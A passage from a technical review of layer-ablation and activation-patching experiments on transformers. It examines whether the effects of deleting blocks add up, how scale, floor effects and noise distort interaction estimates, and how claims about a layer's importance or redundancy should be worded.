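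They then deleted several blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted, reaching only about 20% with ten blocks gone. When they swapped random pairs of blocks, the error also rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

To explain this, Veit and colleagues describe the network as a collection of paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves $2^{44}$ paths, which is about a thousandth of the original number but still many. They conclude that the paths do not strongly depend on one another, and that the network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions.

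Even in a true ensemble, the harms from separate deletions do not simply add. Suppose a model averages ten independent estimates, each with an error variance of 1. The average then has a variance of 0.1. Removing one estimate raises the variance to 0.111, a harm of 0.011. Removing five raises it to 0.2, a harm of 0.1, which is almost twice the sum of the five separate harms. Performance declines smoothly, but each removal does more harm than the one before it.

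Counting paths also cannot explain why some blocks matter more than others, since deleting any block removes exactly half the paths. In a transformer, the differences in importance between blocks are large.

### Skipping and reordering blocks in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-deletion test on a transformer and reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

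In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted each block in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring blocks. They report that models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, though interfering with the first block was catastrophic in every model. In the middle of the stack, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that the order of some of the blocks' operations does not matter, but call for further experiments.

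They also suggest that the later middle blocks tolerate deletion because of redundancy or self-repair. In either case, deleting one block would look harmless, but deleting several together would do more damage than the sum of the single deletions. This tolerance is therefore not evidence that the effects of deletions add.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed stretches of middle blocks, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They skipped the stretch, reversed it, shuffled it, ran its blocks in parallel on the same input, or replaced every block in it with a copy of the central one. They scaled each benchmark so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. Replacing the blocks with copies quickly reduced performance to chance, while the other four changes reduced it gradually. Shuffling did the least damage, followed by reversing, running in parallel and skipping.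 The blocks can therefore still contribute when their inputs come from different blocks than usual, but they are not interchangeable.

The parallel version is the most informative about interactions, because no block in the stretch reads another's output. Sun and colleagues average the outputs of the $M$ parallel blocks. If each output includes the stream that the block read, the result is

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

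Besides cutting the links between blocks, the test shrinks each block's contribution, to a tenth of its normal size when there are ten blocks. Feeding the result back through the parallel blocks several times improved performance, and the best number of repeats grew roughly in proportion to $M$. Sun and colleagues had predicted an improvement because some blocks might act only after others have written something relevant. Repetition may also help simply by restoring the contributions to their normal size.

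Running blocks in parallel hurt performance on GSM8K maths problems much more than on other tasks. In one example, the model set up the right calculation but gave 50.50 as the product of 16.50 and 3. Arithmetic seems to need one block to build on another's result even where other tasks do not.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measures this kind of building directly, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. After skipping an earlier block, the researchers record how much a later block $l$ changes what it adds to the stream:

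$$\frac{\lVert f_l(x_l) - f_l(\bar{x}_l)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x_l)\rVert},$$

where $\bar{x}_l$ is the altered stream. Skipping a block in the first half changed later blocks' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet blocks in the second half still mattered for predicting the token at the current position. Their effect was small mainly on predictions at later positions. The researchers conclude that these blocks make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

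This is some of the best evidence for weak dependence, because it comes from the later blocks themselves rather than the final score. The figures come from only ten maths problems, but they are maximums over all positions and problems, so the typical changes were even smaller. The researchers also subtracted one block's contribution from another's input without letting the change spread further. Most pairs showed little direct effect, but a few scattered pairs showed a strong one, including some whose blocks were far apart.

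*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. In the largest model, which has 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the blocks in the second half had little effect on the blocks after them. Models that do not generate sequences from left to right had a second region of weak influence among the early layers.

Unchanged outputs do not guarantee that the harms add, because two blocks can still interact through the curvature of what follows them.

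### Additive predictions for small components

Additive formulas can work fairly well for components much smaller than blocks. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, studied the 22,720 filters of an image network. They switched off a random 5% of the filters, recorded the correct class's margin over the top-ranked wrong class, and repeated this 100,000 times. For each image, they then fitted one score per filter so that the scores of the remaining filters summed as closely as possible to the recorded margin.

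On new random deletions, predictions from the fitted scores correlated with the true results at 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores measured by deleting each filter alone from the intact model. The additive formula was therefore useful, but the intact-model scores were poor inputs to it. A fitted score reflects a filter's average effect when many other filters are missing, much like the averaged scores in the section on sub-networks.

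Correlation is also a lenient test of additivity, because it ignores errors in overall size. Predictions that were always half the true harm would correlate perfectly with it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the components interact in highly nonlinear ways and treat the additive model as an approximation.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ran a more direct test on single neurons, the units inside an MLP. They studied neurons that influence whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request, and measured how far the logits of words that begin a refusal exceed those of words that begin a compliant answer. In each of four models, they took the 15 highest-ranked neurons, switched off each of the 105 possible pairs in turn, and divided the size of each pair's interaction by the size of its joint effect.

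| Model | Average effect of one neuron (logits) | Interaction, same layer | Interaction, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 6.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 148% | 74% |

The Qwen3-4B figures cover only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5, and in those pairs the effects almost add. In Llama, the interaction between neurons in different layers averages a quarter of the joint effect, which is hard to call negligible. Liu and colleagues treat the last two rows as noise, because the separate effects are too small to measure reliably and dividing by a joint effect near zero gives a huge percentage.

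They also argue that the effects of switching off neurons in the same layer add exactly, because switching off one does not change the input to the others. This is true of the neurons' activations, but when two neurons are switched off, later layers can still respond nonlinearly to the loss of both outputs, as the 6.4% for Llama suggests.

In a second test, they measured 184 pairs of influential neurons from different layers in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, using 16 prompts. They added up the interactions for each prompt and correlated the totals with what the single-neuron effects had failed to explain. The correlations were only 0.20 and 0.18, so they kept the additive ranking. With 16 prompts, however, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.63. The test gives no reason to add pairwise terms to the ranking, but it is too small to show that they wouldn't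 help.

These results do not transfer easily to whole blocks. If two small, smooth changes each become ten times smaller, their separate effects shrink about tenfold and their interaction about a hundredfold. The effects of deleting single neurons can therefore be nearly additive in a model where the effects of deleting whole blocks are not.

### What a smooth average can hide

Veit and colleagues' smooth curve describes deletions chosen at random. The average harm from deleting $k$ random blocks has an exact formula in terms of the interactions defined earlier:

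$$\overline{D}_k = k\,\bar{\mu}_1 + \binom{k}{2}\bar{\mu}_2 + \binom{k}{3}\bar{\mu}_3 + \dots$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_1$ is the average score of a block, $\bar{\mu}_2$ is the average interaction of a pair, and so on for larger groups. The curve depends only on these averages, so it would be a straight line if half the pairs had an interaction of +0.5, the other half had −0.5, and larger groups had none.

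Averaging over many weak interactions can also hide a few strong ones. Suppose each of 20 blocks causes a harm of 0.1 when deleted alone, and the only interaction is an extra harm of 0.8 when both blocks in one pair of duplicates are deleted. Deleting two random blocks then causes an average harm of 0.204, and deleting ten causes 1.19. If the harms simply added, these averages would be 0.2 and 1.0. The average harm rises gently as more blocks are deleted, but deleting the two duplicates causes a harm of 1.0, five times the sum of their individual harms.

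The deletion results in earlier sections therefore do not refute all the claims about weak dependence. Many middle blocks are individually dispensable on ordinary text, models often degrade gradually as they lose middle blocks, and these blocks tolerate unfamiliar inputs. The effects of some small deletions of real blocks also nearly add, as when Su and colleagues removed two groups from Llama-3.1-8B.

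Blocks can still depend substantially on one another. When six groups were deleted from the same model, the effects were much further from adding up, and EvoPress reports a case where deleting more blocks did less harm.

Whether even a single block is dispensable depends on the test. Song and colleagues' study of layer roles deleted individual blocks from Qwen3-8B and had the model write out solutions to GSM8K problems. Deleting several of the blocks well past the first few, such as layers 23 and 35, reduced accuracy substantially, with the worst loss exceeding 50 percentage points.

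### Perplexity and loss

Whether two effects add depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 10 and two deletions each multiply it by 1.2. Either deletion alone raises perplexity by 2, but both together raise it by 4.4, which is 0.4 more than the sum and looks like an interaction. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so each deletion raises the loss by 0.1823 and both together raise it by 0.3646, which means the effects add exactly on that scale.

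The discrepancy grows with the damage. If each deletion multiplied perplexity by 5, starting from 10, perplexity would rise by 40 for each deletion alone and by 240 for both together. The joint rise would be three times the sum of the separate rises, even though the deletions don't interact in the loss.

Published figures for GPT-2 Medium show how much this matters in a mild case. *No Free Swap* reports a perplexity of 19.19 for the intact model, and 20.17, 20.43 and 20.23 after deleting only block 5, 13 or 15, respectively. The table gives the results of joint deletions on both scales.

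| Deleted blocks | Rise in perplexity | Sum of separate rises | Rise in loss | Sum of separate rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 0.111 | 0.103 |
| 5, 13 and 15 | 4.27 | 3.26 | 0.201 | 0.165 |

The paper describes this as damage that grows faster than the sum. About a fifth of the excess in perplexity arises because increases that add in loss multiply in perplexity. The scale doesn't explain the rest, because deleting all three blocks together also raises the loss by 22% more than the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone.

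Neither perplexity nor loss is the correct scale in every setting, but some findings hold on both, because converting one to the other never changes which of two models is worse. For example, if deleting another block improves an already pruned model, or if two blocks swap places in the importance ranking after a third is removed, the effect appears on both scales.

### Chance floors and thresholds

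Accuracy can understate the joint harm of two deletions. Suppose each deletion alone lowers accuracy from 80% to 30% on a test with four options. The separate losses add up to 100 points, but guessing still gives 25%, so the joint loss will be about 55 points at most. The measured interaction, which is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses, is then about −45 or lower, whether the blocks are duplicates, work independently, or pass information from one to the other. Correcting the scores for guessing does not help, because each block then scores 0.91, for a sum of 1.82, and the joint score still cannot exceed 1.

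The VGG network is an extreme case. Deleting any single layer already reduces it to chance, so any pair of layers would appear to have a large negative interaction, regardless of how their computations are related.

Accuracy can also create a positive interaction. Suppose the correct answer leads the next best by 3 logits, and two deletions each reduce the lead by 2, with effects that add exactly. The model still answers correctly after either deletion but is wrong after both, so the deletions interact in accuracy even though they don't in logits. Averaging over many questions with different leads smooths out these jumps, but accuracy still need not fall linearly as the leads shrink.

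Measuring the lead itself, as Shah and colleagues do, avoids this threshold. Another option is to reduce each block's output by a fraction instead of deleting the block, which keeps the model away from the floor. But partial reduction doesn't measure the effect of deletion, and large interactions may appear only when the blocks are removed completely.

### Noise in small calibration sets

Calculating the interaction between two blocks takes four measurements: the intact model, the model without each block, and the model without both. If the measurements have independent errors, each with standard error $s$, the interaction has a standard error of $2s$. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 60%, $s$ is 2.2 percentage points and the interaction's standard error is 4.4 points, so an apparent interaction of 8 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions for all four measurements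 usually reduces the error, because differences in the questions' difficulty largely cancel.

Searching for the strongest interaction makes the problem worse. A 32-block model has 496 pairs. If none of them interacted and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest measured value would still be about three standard errors above zero. Researchers therefore need to measure the strongest pairs again on new text.

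No Free Swap checks for noise in two ways. For GPT-2 Medium, it compares rankings of all 276 pairs of blocks based on 20 prompts and on 100 prompts, and finds a correlation of 0.92. For some of the larger models, it resamples the evaluation passages 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in perplexity. After three blocks were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the measured perplexity for one method was 11.65, with a 95% interval of 10.49 to 13.10. A difference of a few tenths between two such models could be noise, though resampling the difference itself would be a sharper test, because both models are evaluated on the same passages.

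### Calibration compared with search

If strong interactions make one-shot scores unreliable, a better search should find better sets of blocks to remove. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* tests this by running seven selection methods on three 8-billion-parameter models, with seven or nine blocks removed. Each method was calibrated using either perplexity on web text (C4) or a likelihood margin on commonsense questions.

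The calibration setting affected perplexity much more than the search method did. When seven blocks were removed from Llama-3.1-8B using C4 as the calibration text, average perplexity on three text collections ranged from 19.6 to 21.0 across the seven methods. One-shot pruning gave 21.0 with C4 and 166.3 with the commonsense questions.

On reasoning tests, however, changing the setting moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. The title's claim that calibration matters more than search therefore holds for perplexity and for which blocks the methods remove, but not for accuracy, as the paper acknowledges.

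More searching can also overfit the calibration text. These are the perplexities of Llama-3.1-8B after removing nine blocks, with C4 as the calibration text.

| Method | C4 | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 8.37 | 6.24 | 16.21 |
| One-shot | 22.71 | 20.85 | 41.02 |
| Re-scored after each deletion | 21.71 | 34.77 | 93.28 |
| Beam search | 21.28 | 17.88 | 37.35 |

Re-scoring slightly improved the C4 result but made the other two much worse. Beam search did best on all three, so more extensive search sometimes helped. Each experiment used only 64 calibration samples and one random seed, so chance could have affected the results considerably.

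The two settings also differ in objective and data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Interactions between blocks may be strong even when different search methods perform similarly. Removing any of many different sets of blocks may do similar harm, so a method can choose a good set even if it predicts the joint effects badly.

### Replacing a block and swapping two

Researchers sometimes test whether two blocks are redundant without deleting either. No Free Swap compares two such tests. Replacement copies one block's weights into the other's position, so the model runs one block twice and the other not at all. Interchange swaps their positions, so both still run. Both tests measure how far the model's predictions move from the original, using KL divergence.

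The replacement and interchange tests gave different results for Qwen3-8B. The paper treats two blocks as similar if their score is below 0.10. Among 102 pairs of blocks up to three positions apart, 18 scored below that limit under interchange, but none did under replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs scored below 0.05 even under replacement.

The paper then used each test to choose blocks for deletion. The table shows the percentage rise in perplexity.

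| Selection method | Qwen3-8B, 3 deleted | Qwen3-8B, 5 deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 deleted | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10.2 | 45.4 | 40.3 | 85.0 |
| Replacement | 48.1 | 116.5 | 39.1 | 84.7 |
| SLEB (re-scoring) | 11.2 | 46.2 | 28.3 | 57.2 |
| One random set | 17.2 | not given | 40.4 | 142.1 |

In Qwen, interchange was a far better guide to which blocks to delete than replacement, which did worse than a random choice of three blocks. In Llama, the two tied, and both clearly beat random choice when one or five blocks were deleted but only matched it when three were. The interchange figures for Qwen come from a version that chooses blocks close together. A version that spreads its choices out raised perplexity by 15.3% and 55.1%, still much less than replacement did.

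If two blocks can change places without much effect, it does not follow that each is nearly independent of the other's output, contrary to the argument in *No Free Swap*. The two linear blocks in the mathematical section interact, yet they give the same output in either order. Two identical blocks would also pass both the replacement test and the interchange test perfectly, even if removing both made the model fail. The same objection applies to treating the mild effects of Lad and colleagues' swaps as evidence of additivity.

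### Checks for a claim of interaction

A sound claim that two blocks interact needs several checks:

- Delete each block alone and both together, and measure all the models on the same texts.
- Report the result as loss or a logit difference as well as perplexity or accuracy, unless the claim concerns only the order of the models.
- Confirm that neither the separate deletions nor the joint one pushes the model to its floor.
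- Estimate the uncertainty of the interaction itself, and measure pairs found by a search again on new text.
- Compare the result with other pairs that have similar separate effects and positions.
- Repeat the measurement with another kind of ablation and another task before describing the interaction as a general property of the blocks.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small pass most of these checks, though only for one task in one small model. Su and colleagues' positive interactions between non-critical groups are also well supported, because they appear in the loss and persist under mean ablation. Their large negative interactions between critical groups fail the floor check, and Ding and colleagues' example of a better pair to delete fails the noise check.

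## What one layer's importance score can be said to measure

Researchers score a layer's importance by changing that layer and measuring the effect on the whole model, so the score partly reflects the other layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues isolate the other layers' contribution for activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. They studied attention heads and MLP sublayers, but the same algebra applies to a whole block, because the residual stream carries information around a block as well as through it.

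### Natural and pure indirect effects

The model answers a clean prompt $a$ correctly, while a corrupted prompt $a'$ lacks something the answer depends on. $Y$ is a score for the correct answer, such as its logit minus the logit of a wrong answer. For a component $M$, $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score when the model runs on $a$ but $M$'s output is replaced with its output from a run on $a'$.

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the drop in score from corrupting $M$ during a clean run. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from restoring $M$ during a corrupted run.

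$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Both measurements swap the same two outputs of $M$, and only the state of the rest of the model differs. The gap between them is the interaction between $M$ and everything that bypasses it:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

Judea Pearl introduced the natural indirect effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. He kept the rest of the system in its baseline state, so his quantity is the same one that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure.

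Suppose, for example, that $M$ carries a signal $m$ and everything that bypasses $M$ carries a signal $r$. Each signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| How the model forms its score | Clean run | Clean run, $M$ corrupted | Corrupted run, $M$ restored | Corrupted run | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each signal, added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
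| Needs both signals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs either signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to explain why the two directions of patching find different components. In an AND gate, the answer needs both signals, so corrupting $M$ breaks the answer, but restoring $M$ alone doesn't recover it. In an OR gate, either signal is enough, so restoring $M$ recovers the answer, but corrupting $M$ alone has no effect.

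*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar case from medicine, Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the active proteins work without the other, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

A deletion score resembles the NIE because the rest of the model runs on its ordinary input. It has no matching PIE because the zeros that replace the block's output don't come from a second prompt.

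### The two measures in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts of the name task, in which the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. The corrupted prompts had the same wording but new names, none repeated. The table shows four heads, with ranks out of 144. The S-Inhibition head makes the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and the negative name mover promotes the wrong name.

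| Head | PIE | Rank | NIE | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (layer 9, head 9) | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| S-Inhibition (layer 8, head 6) | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| Induction (layer 5, head 5) | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| Negative name mover (layer 10, head 7) | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |

Restoring the name mover head in a corrupted run has a larger effect than restoring any other head, but removing it from a clean run does little damage. Restoring the S-Inhibition head alone doesn't help, but corrupting it in a clean run does more damage than corrupting any other head.

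Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. Ranking by NIE drops four backup heads from 4th–12th place to 15th–128th. The known circuit has 26 heads, and ranking by PIE pushes eight of the nine heads that detect repetition or pass on position out of the top 26. Subtracting the interaction therefore doesn't give a truer measure of importance. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that epidemiologists should treat this kind of interaction as information rather than a statistical nuisance, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view for language models.

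### When the two measures agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give an exact formula for the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in $M$'s output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses $M$. Let $\bar{H}$ be the Hessian of the later computation, averaged over the states that lie between the four runs. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B.$$

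The interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar outputs or if the later computation is nearly linear, and it is zero if later layers just add the two effects. Unlike the interaction between two deleted blocks, it has no composition term, because the experiment fixes $M$'s output in every run. A completely linear network has no INT, even though two of its blocks can interact when deleted.

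The choice of corrupted prompt affects how well NIE and PIE agree. The table gives their rank correlation across all heads.

| Task | Model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Name task | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Name task | GPT-2 small | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |
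| Name task | GPT-2 medium | New names, none repeated | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | GPT-2 XL | Starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

These correlations include many heads with effects near zero, so a low correlation partly reflects changes in the order of unimportant heads. Those changes can't explain why the leading name mover falls from first place to twelfth.

The two rows for the name task in GPT-2 small differ only in the comparison prompt. With swapped names, ranking heads by NIE would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including the one that ranks second when the names are new. Swapping the names preserves the repetition these heads help detect, so the comparison barely tests them.

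A scoring method can work on some standard test models and still fail on a trained one. Tracr, for example, compiles written programs into small transformers that researchers use to check methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and pair of inputs. The compiler stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, so later steps rarely combine a component's output with anything else that the corruption changes.

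### Interaction with the rest of the model and between two components

INT concerns one component and the rest of the model, and measuring it takes two inputs. The interaction $I(A,B)$ used for deletions, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the cross-interaction, concerns two components. To measure it, the experimenter runs the model on a single input and removes or patches the components separately and together.

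The measurements covered the early MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small on the task of completing a range of years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour endings above 32. The score is the average logit of those endings minus the average logit of the others. Each ablation replaced an MLP's output with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01.

With blocks numbered from 0, ablating the MLP of block 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the MLP of block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP therefore matters more when the other is missing, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that their functions overlap. The measured importance of block 1's MLP is 0.374 when block 2's MLP is present and 0.590 when it is missing.

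| MLP already ablated | Further drop from ablating the MLP of block 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.374 |
| Block 0 | 0.088 |
| Block 2 | 0.590 |
| Block 3 | 0.335 |

A component's INT doesn't predict its interactions with particular components. In the name task, one backup head in layer 11 has an INT of only 0.002, but it lowers the correct name's lead by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the three name movers are ablated. Three other backup heads have clearly negative INTs, yet ablating the name movers changes their effects by at most 0.02.

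Some evidence points to much weaker dependence. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, changed the output of an S-Inhibition head and tested whether a name mover's effect stayed the same. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had set in advance. They still call the result exploratory because numerical noise prevented a comparison with control heads.

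However, this experiment forced the name mover to produce chosen outputs, while an S-Inhibition head works mainly by changing a name mover's output. The result shows that a given name mover output has nearly the same effect whether or not the earlier head has changed, but the experiment did not test whether the name mover would still produce that output. Deleting an earlier layer changes what later layers output, so their deletion scores can still change substantially.

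### Why importance is not a property of one layer

Before measuring a deletion score, researchers must choose which other layers are present, which texts the model reads, which metric grades its output, and what replaces the layer's output. A complete label for the score of layer $l$ would be

$$D(l \mid S,\ \text{data},\ \text{metric},\ \text{replacement}),$$

where $S$ is the set of components already removed.

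Each of these choices can change a layer's score without changing its weights. The MLP of block 1 scores from 0.088 to 0.590 depending on $S$. Deleting block 23 of Mistral-7B helps with maths problems and hurts with programming tasks. Middle and deep blocks matter more when a model writes out its answers than when it rates the options on a test. In GPT-2 small, most of the damage from zeroing a component came from inserting zeros rather than from losing the component's information. The score therefore describes the layer together with the other layers, the data, the metric and the intervention.

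A layer's importance score depends on which other layers are in the model, but it is still a matter of fact that anyone can measure and check. A reported score is incomplete unless it specifies which other layers were present when it was measured.

One importance score can describe a layer regardless of which others are removed only if the layer doesn't interact with them. Otherwise, a full description would list the layer's score for every set of other layers that could be removed. In a 32-block model, that list has about 2.1 billion entries for a single combination of data, metric and replacement. Even the full list doesn't describe the layer alone, because the entries also depend on the other layers' weights. A Shapley value averages the list, but the result depends on how much each set of removed layers counts toward the average.

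*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) draws on the philosophy of causation to reach a related conclusion. Ablation experiments usually treat a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. This test fails when two causes are each sufficient. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the test implies that neither rock did. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's matters only when Suzy's is absent. Mueller compares this second case to backup heads and the Hydra effect.

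A layer can also affect another layer without affecting the answer. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A block is like the boulder if a later block fully corrects its error. Deleting it changes what the later block does but leaves the answer unchanged.

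Mueller accepts that such cases may be less common than the examples suggest. As of 2024, no one had demonstrated components in a large language model that act at the same time and are each sufficient alone to produce the effect. More often, several causes of one effect add up, so each can still be detected. The two MLPs above fall in between, since removing either one has a clear effect, but a larger one when the other has already been removed.

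How much the missing context matters also varies. When Su and colleagues deleted only two groups of blocks from Llama-3.1-8B, the scores measured on the intact model were nearly enough to predict the combined harm.

### The intact model as the context that matters

Someone who uses intact-model scores can accept all of this and still argue that the importance that matters is what a layer contributes to the intact model, because people run that model and not the billions of versions with layers removed.

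If deleting one block lowers a model's accuracy on a set of questions, the model depends on that block for those questions, regardless of what would happen if other blocks were deleted. The drop in accuracy is also the right score for choosing a single block to remove. Mueller accepts that knowing which components measurably affect the output may be enough for someone who only wants to predict performance, for example when editing or pruning a model.

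If two layers supply the same information, the model may use both without depending on either, because removing one leaves the information available from the other. A score of zero therefore shows that the model can do without the layer on that test, but the model may still use the layer when it is present.

Even in the intact model, the context varies because each prompt puts the other layers in a different state. The leading name mover's NIE averages 0.29, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.60 across prompts. The average is estimated precisely, but it is a poor predictor of the head's effect on any one prompt.

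The reply does not address which layers can be removed together. After the first deletion, the shortened model is the one that runs, so the same reasoning now supports using scores from that model. Measuring more single components of the intact model would not settle which layers can be removed together.

Kadu and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which each component's output is a linear function of the earlier ones and the answer is a cubic formula in those outputs. With two components, the formula has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time leaves 3 dimensions undetermined. With five components, it leaves 40 of 56 undetermined. In trained models, they find that single-component patching always gives some evidence about such terms, but usually far weaker evidence than patching both components together.

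The reply also doesn't cover what a layer computes. In the name task, the S-Inhibition head has the highest NIE, but the name movers are the heads that copy the name to the output. The name mover with the largest PIE ranks only twelfth by NIE. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for refusals of harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, researchers can conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts.

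### Wording a claim about a layer

Several researchers want papers to state such limits. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they measured, the intervention they used, and the rival explanations that their evidence cannot separate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes each effect as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, also want papers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and backup components violate that assumption. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions, but they chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common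 the omission is.

Three common statements about layers show what more careful wording involves.

### "This layer is redundant"

A small deletion score supports a claim such as "Deleting block 21 alone raised the model's loss on these web texts by 0.02." It doesn't show that the layer is "redundant," which would imply either that another layer does the same job or that we can remove the layer along with others.

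To show that another layer does the same job as the first, researchers need to identify that layer and delete both. Deleting both should do clearly more harm than the sum of the harms from deleting each alone. Layers that contribute different things to the same answer can also produce this pattern, so researchers should check that the second layer supplies the missing content when the first is gone. To show that a layer can be removed along with others, they need to delete the whole set and report the combined result.

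For the second kind of redundancy, there may be no unique set of redundant layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* calls a layer redundant, for a given objective and dataset, if it belongs to the best set to remove. Seven search methods each used perplexity to choose seven blocks to remove from Qwen3-8B. No block appeared in all seven sets, and 19 different blocks appeared in at least one. On average, two methods shared fewer than four of their seven choices. Yet six of the seven pruned models had similar average perplexities, from 22.9 to 25.9. If several different sets work about equally well, we can say that the seven blocks in one set are removable together, but not that they are the redundant ones.

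### "This layer is harmful"

The sentence "Deleting block 23 of Mistral-7B raises accuracy on MathInstruct" specifies the model, the intervention, the metric and the data. Calling the block harmful omits all four and hides the loss of accuracy that Hinostroza and colleagues measured on CodeAlpaca.

*Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) describes similar cases in vision-language models. Bypassing one layer can improve a model's results on a task, but which layer to bypass differs between models, even for the same task. In some cases, a search found no second layer whose removal helped.

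Whether a component helps or does harm can also depend on the other components. GPT-2 small has 118 heads outside the known circuit for the name task. Ablating the whole group lowers the correct name's lead by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit's 26 heads are already ablated.

To show that a layer harms performance on a task, researchers need to repeat the measurement on new questions, because the best result among 32 trial deletions probably includes some luck. To show that the layer is harmful in general, they need the same result on many tasks and after removing other layers. Block 23 already fails to give the same result across tasks. To show that the layer writes wrong information, they need to examine what it adds to the residual stream, because a gain in accuracy is not enough evidence.

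### "Deep layers do little"

The statement that deep blocks are unimportant can mean that they barely change the direction of the residual stream, that deleting any one of them does little harm, or that deleting all of them does little harm. Low cosine-distance scores support only the first claim, and single deletions support only the second.

Many small interactions between layers can add up to a large joint effect, so testing a claim about deep layers as a group requires deleting them together.

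The claim also needs to name the model, the task and the form of the test, because Song and colleagues found that the role of deep layers depends on all three. How researchers choose which blocks to delete matters too. Hinostroza and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B's scores on GSM8K maths problems fell soon after they began deleting blocks by cosine similarity, but hardly changed after they deleted two blocks chosen by accuracy.

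One supportable claim is that deleting any one block beyond the first few barely changes LLaMA-3.1-8B's MMLU score when the test compares the likelihoods of given answers. To extend this claim to the model's general abilities, researchers would need to have the model write its own answers, test it on several kinds of task, and delete several blocks at once. They should also report whether they retrained ("healed") the model before testing it, since retraining can make up for the loss of layers that mattered.
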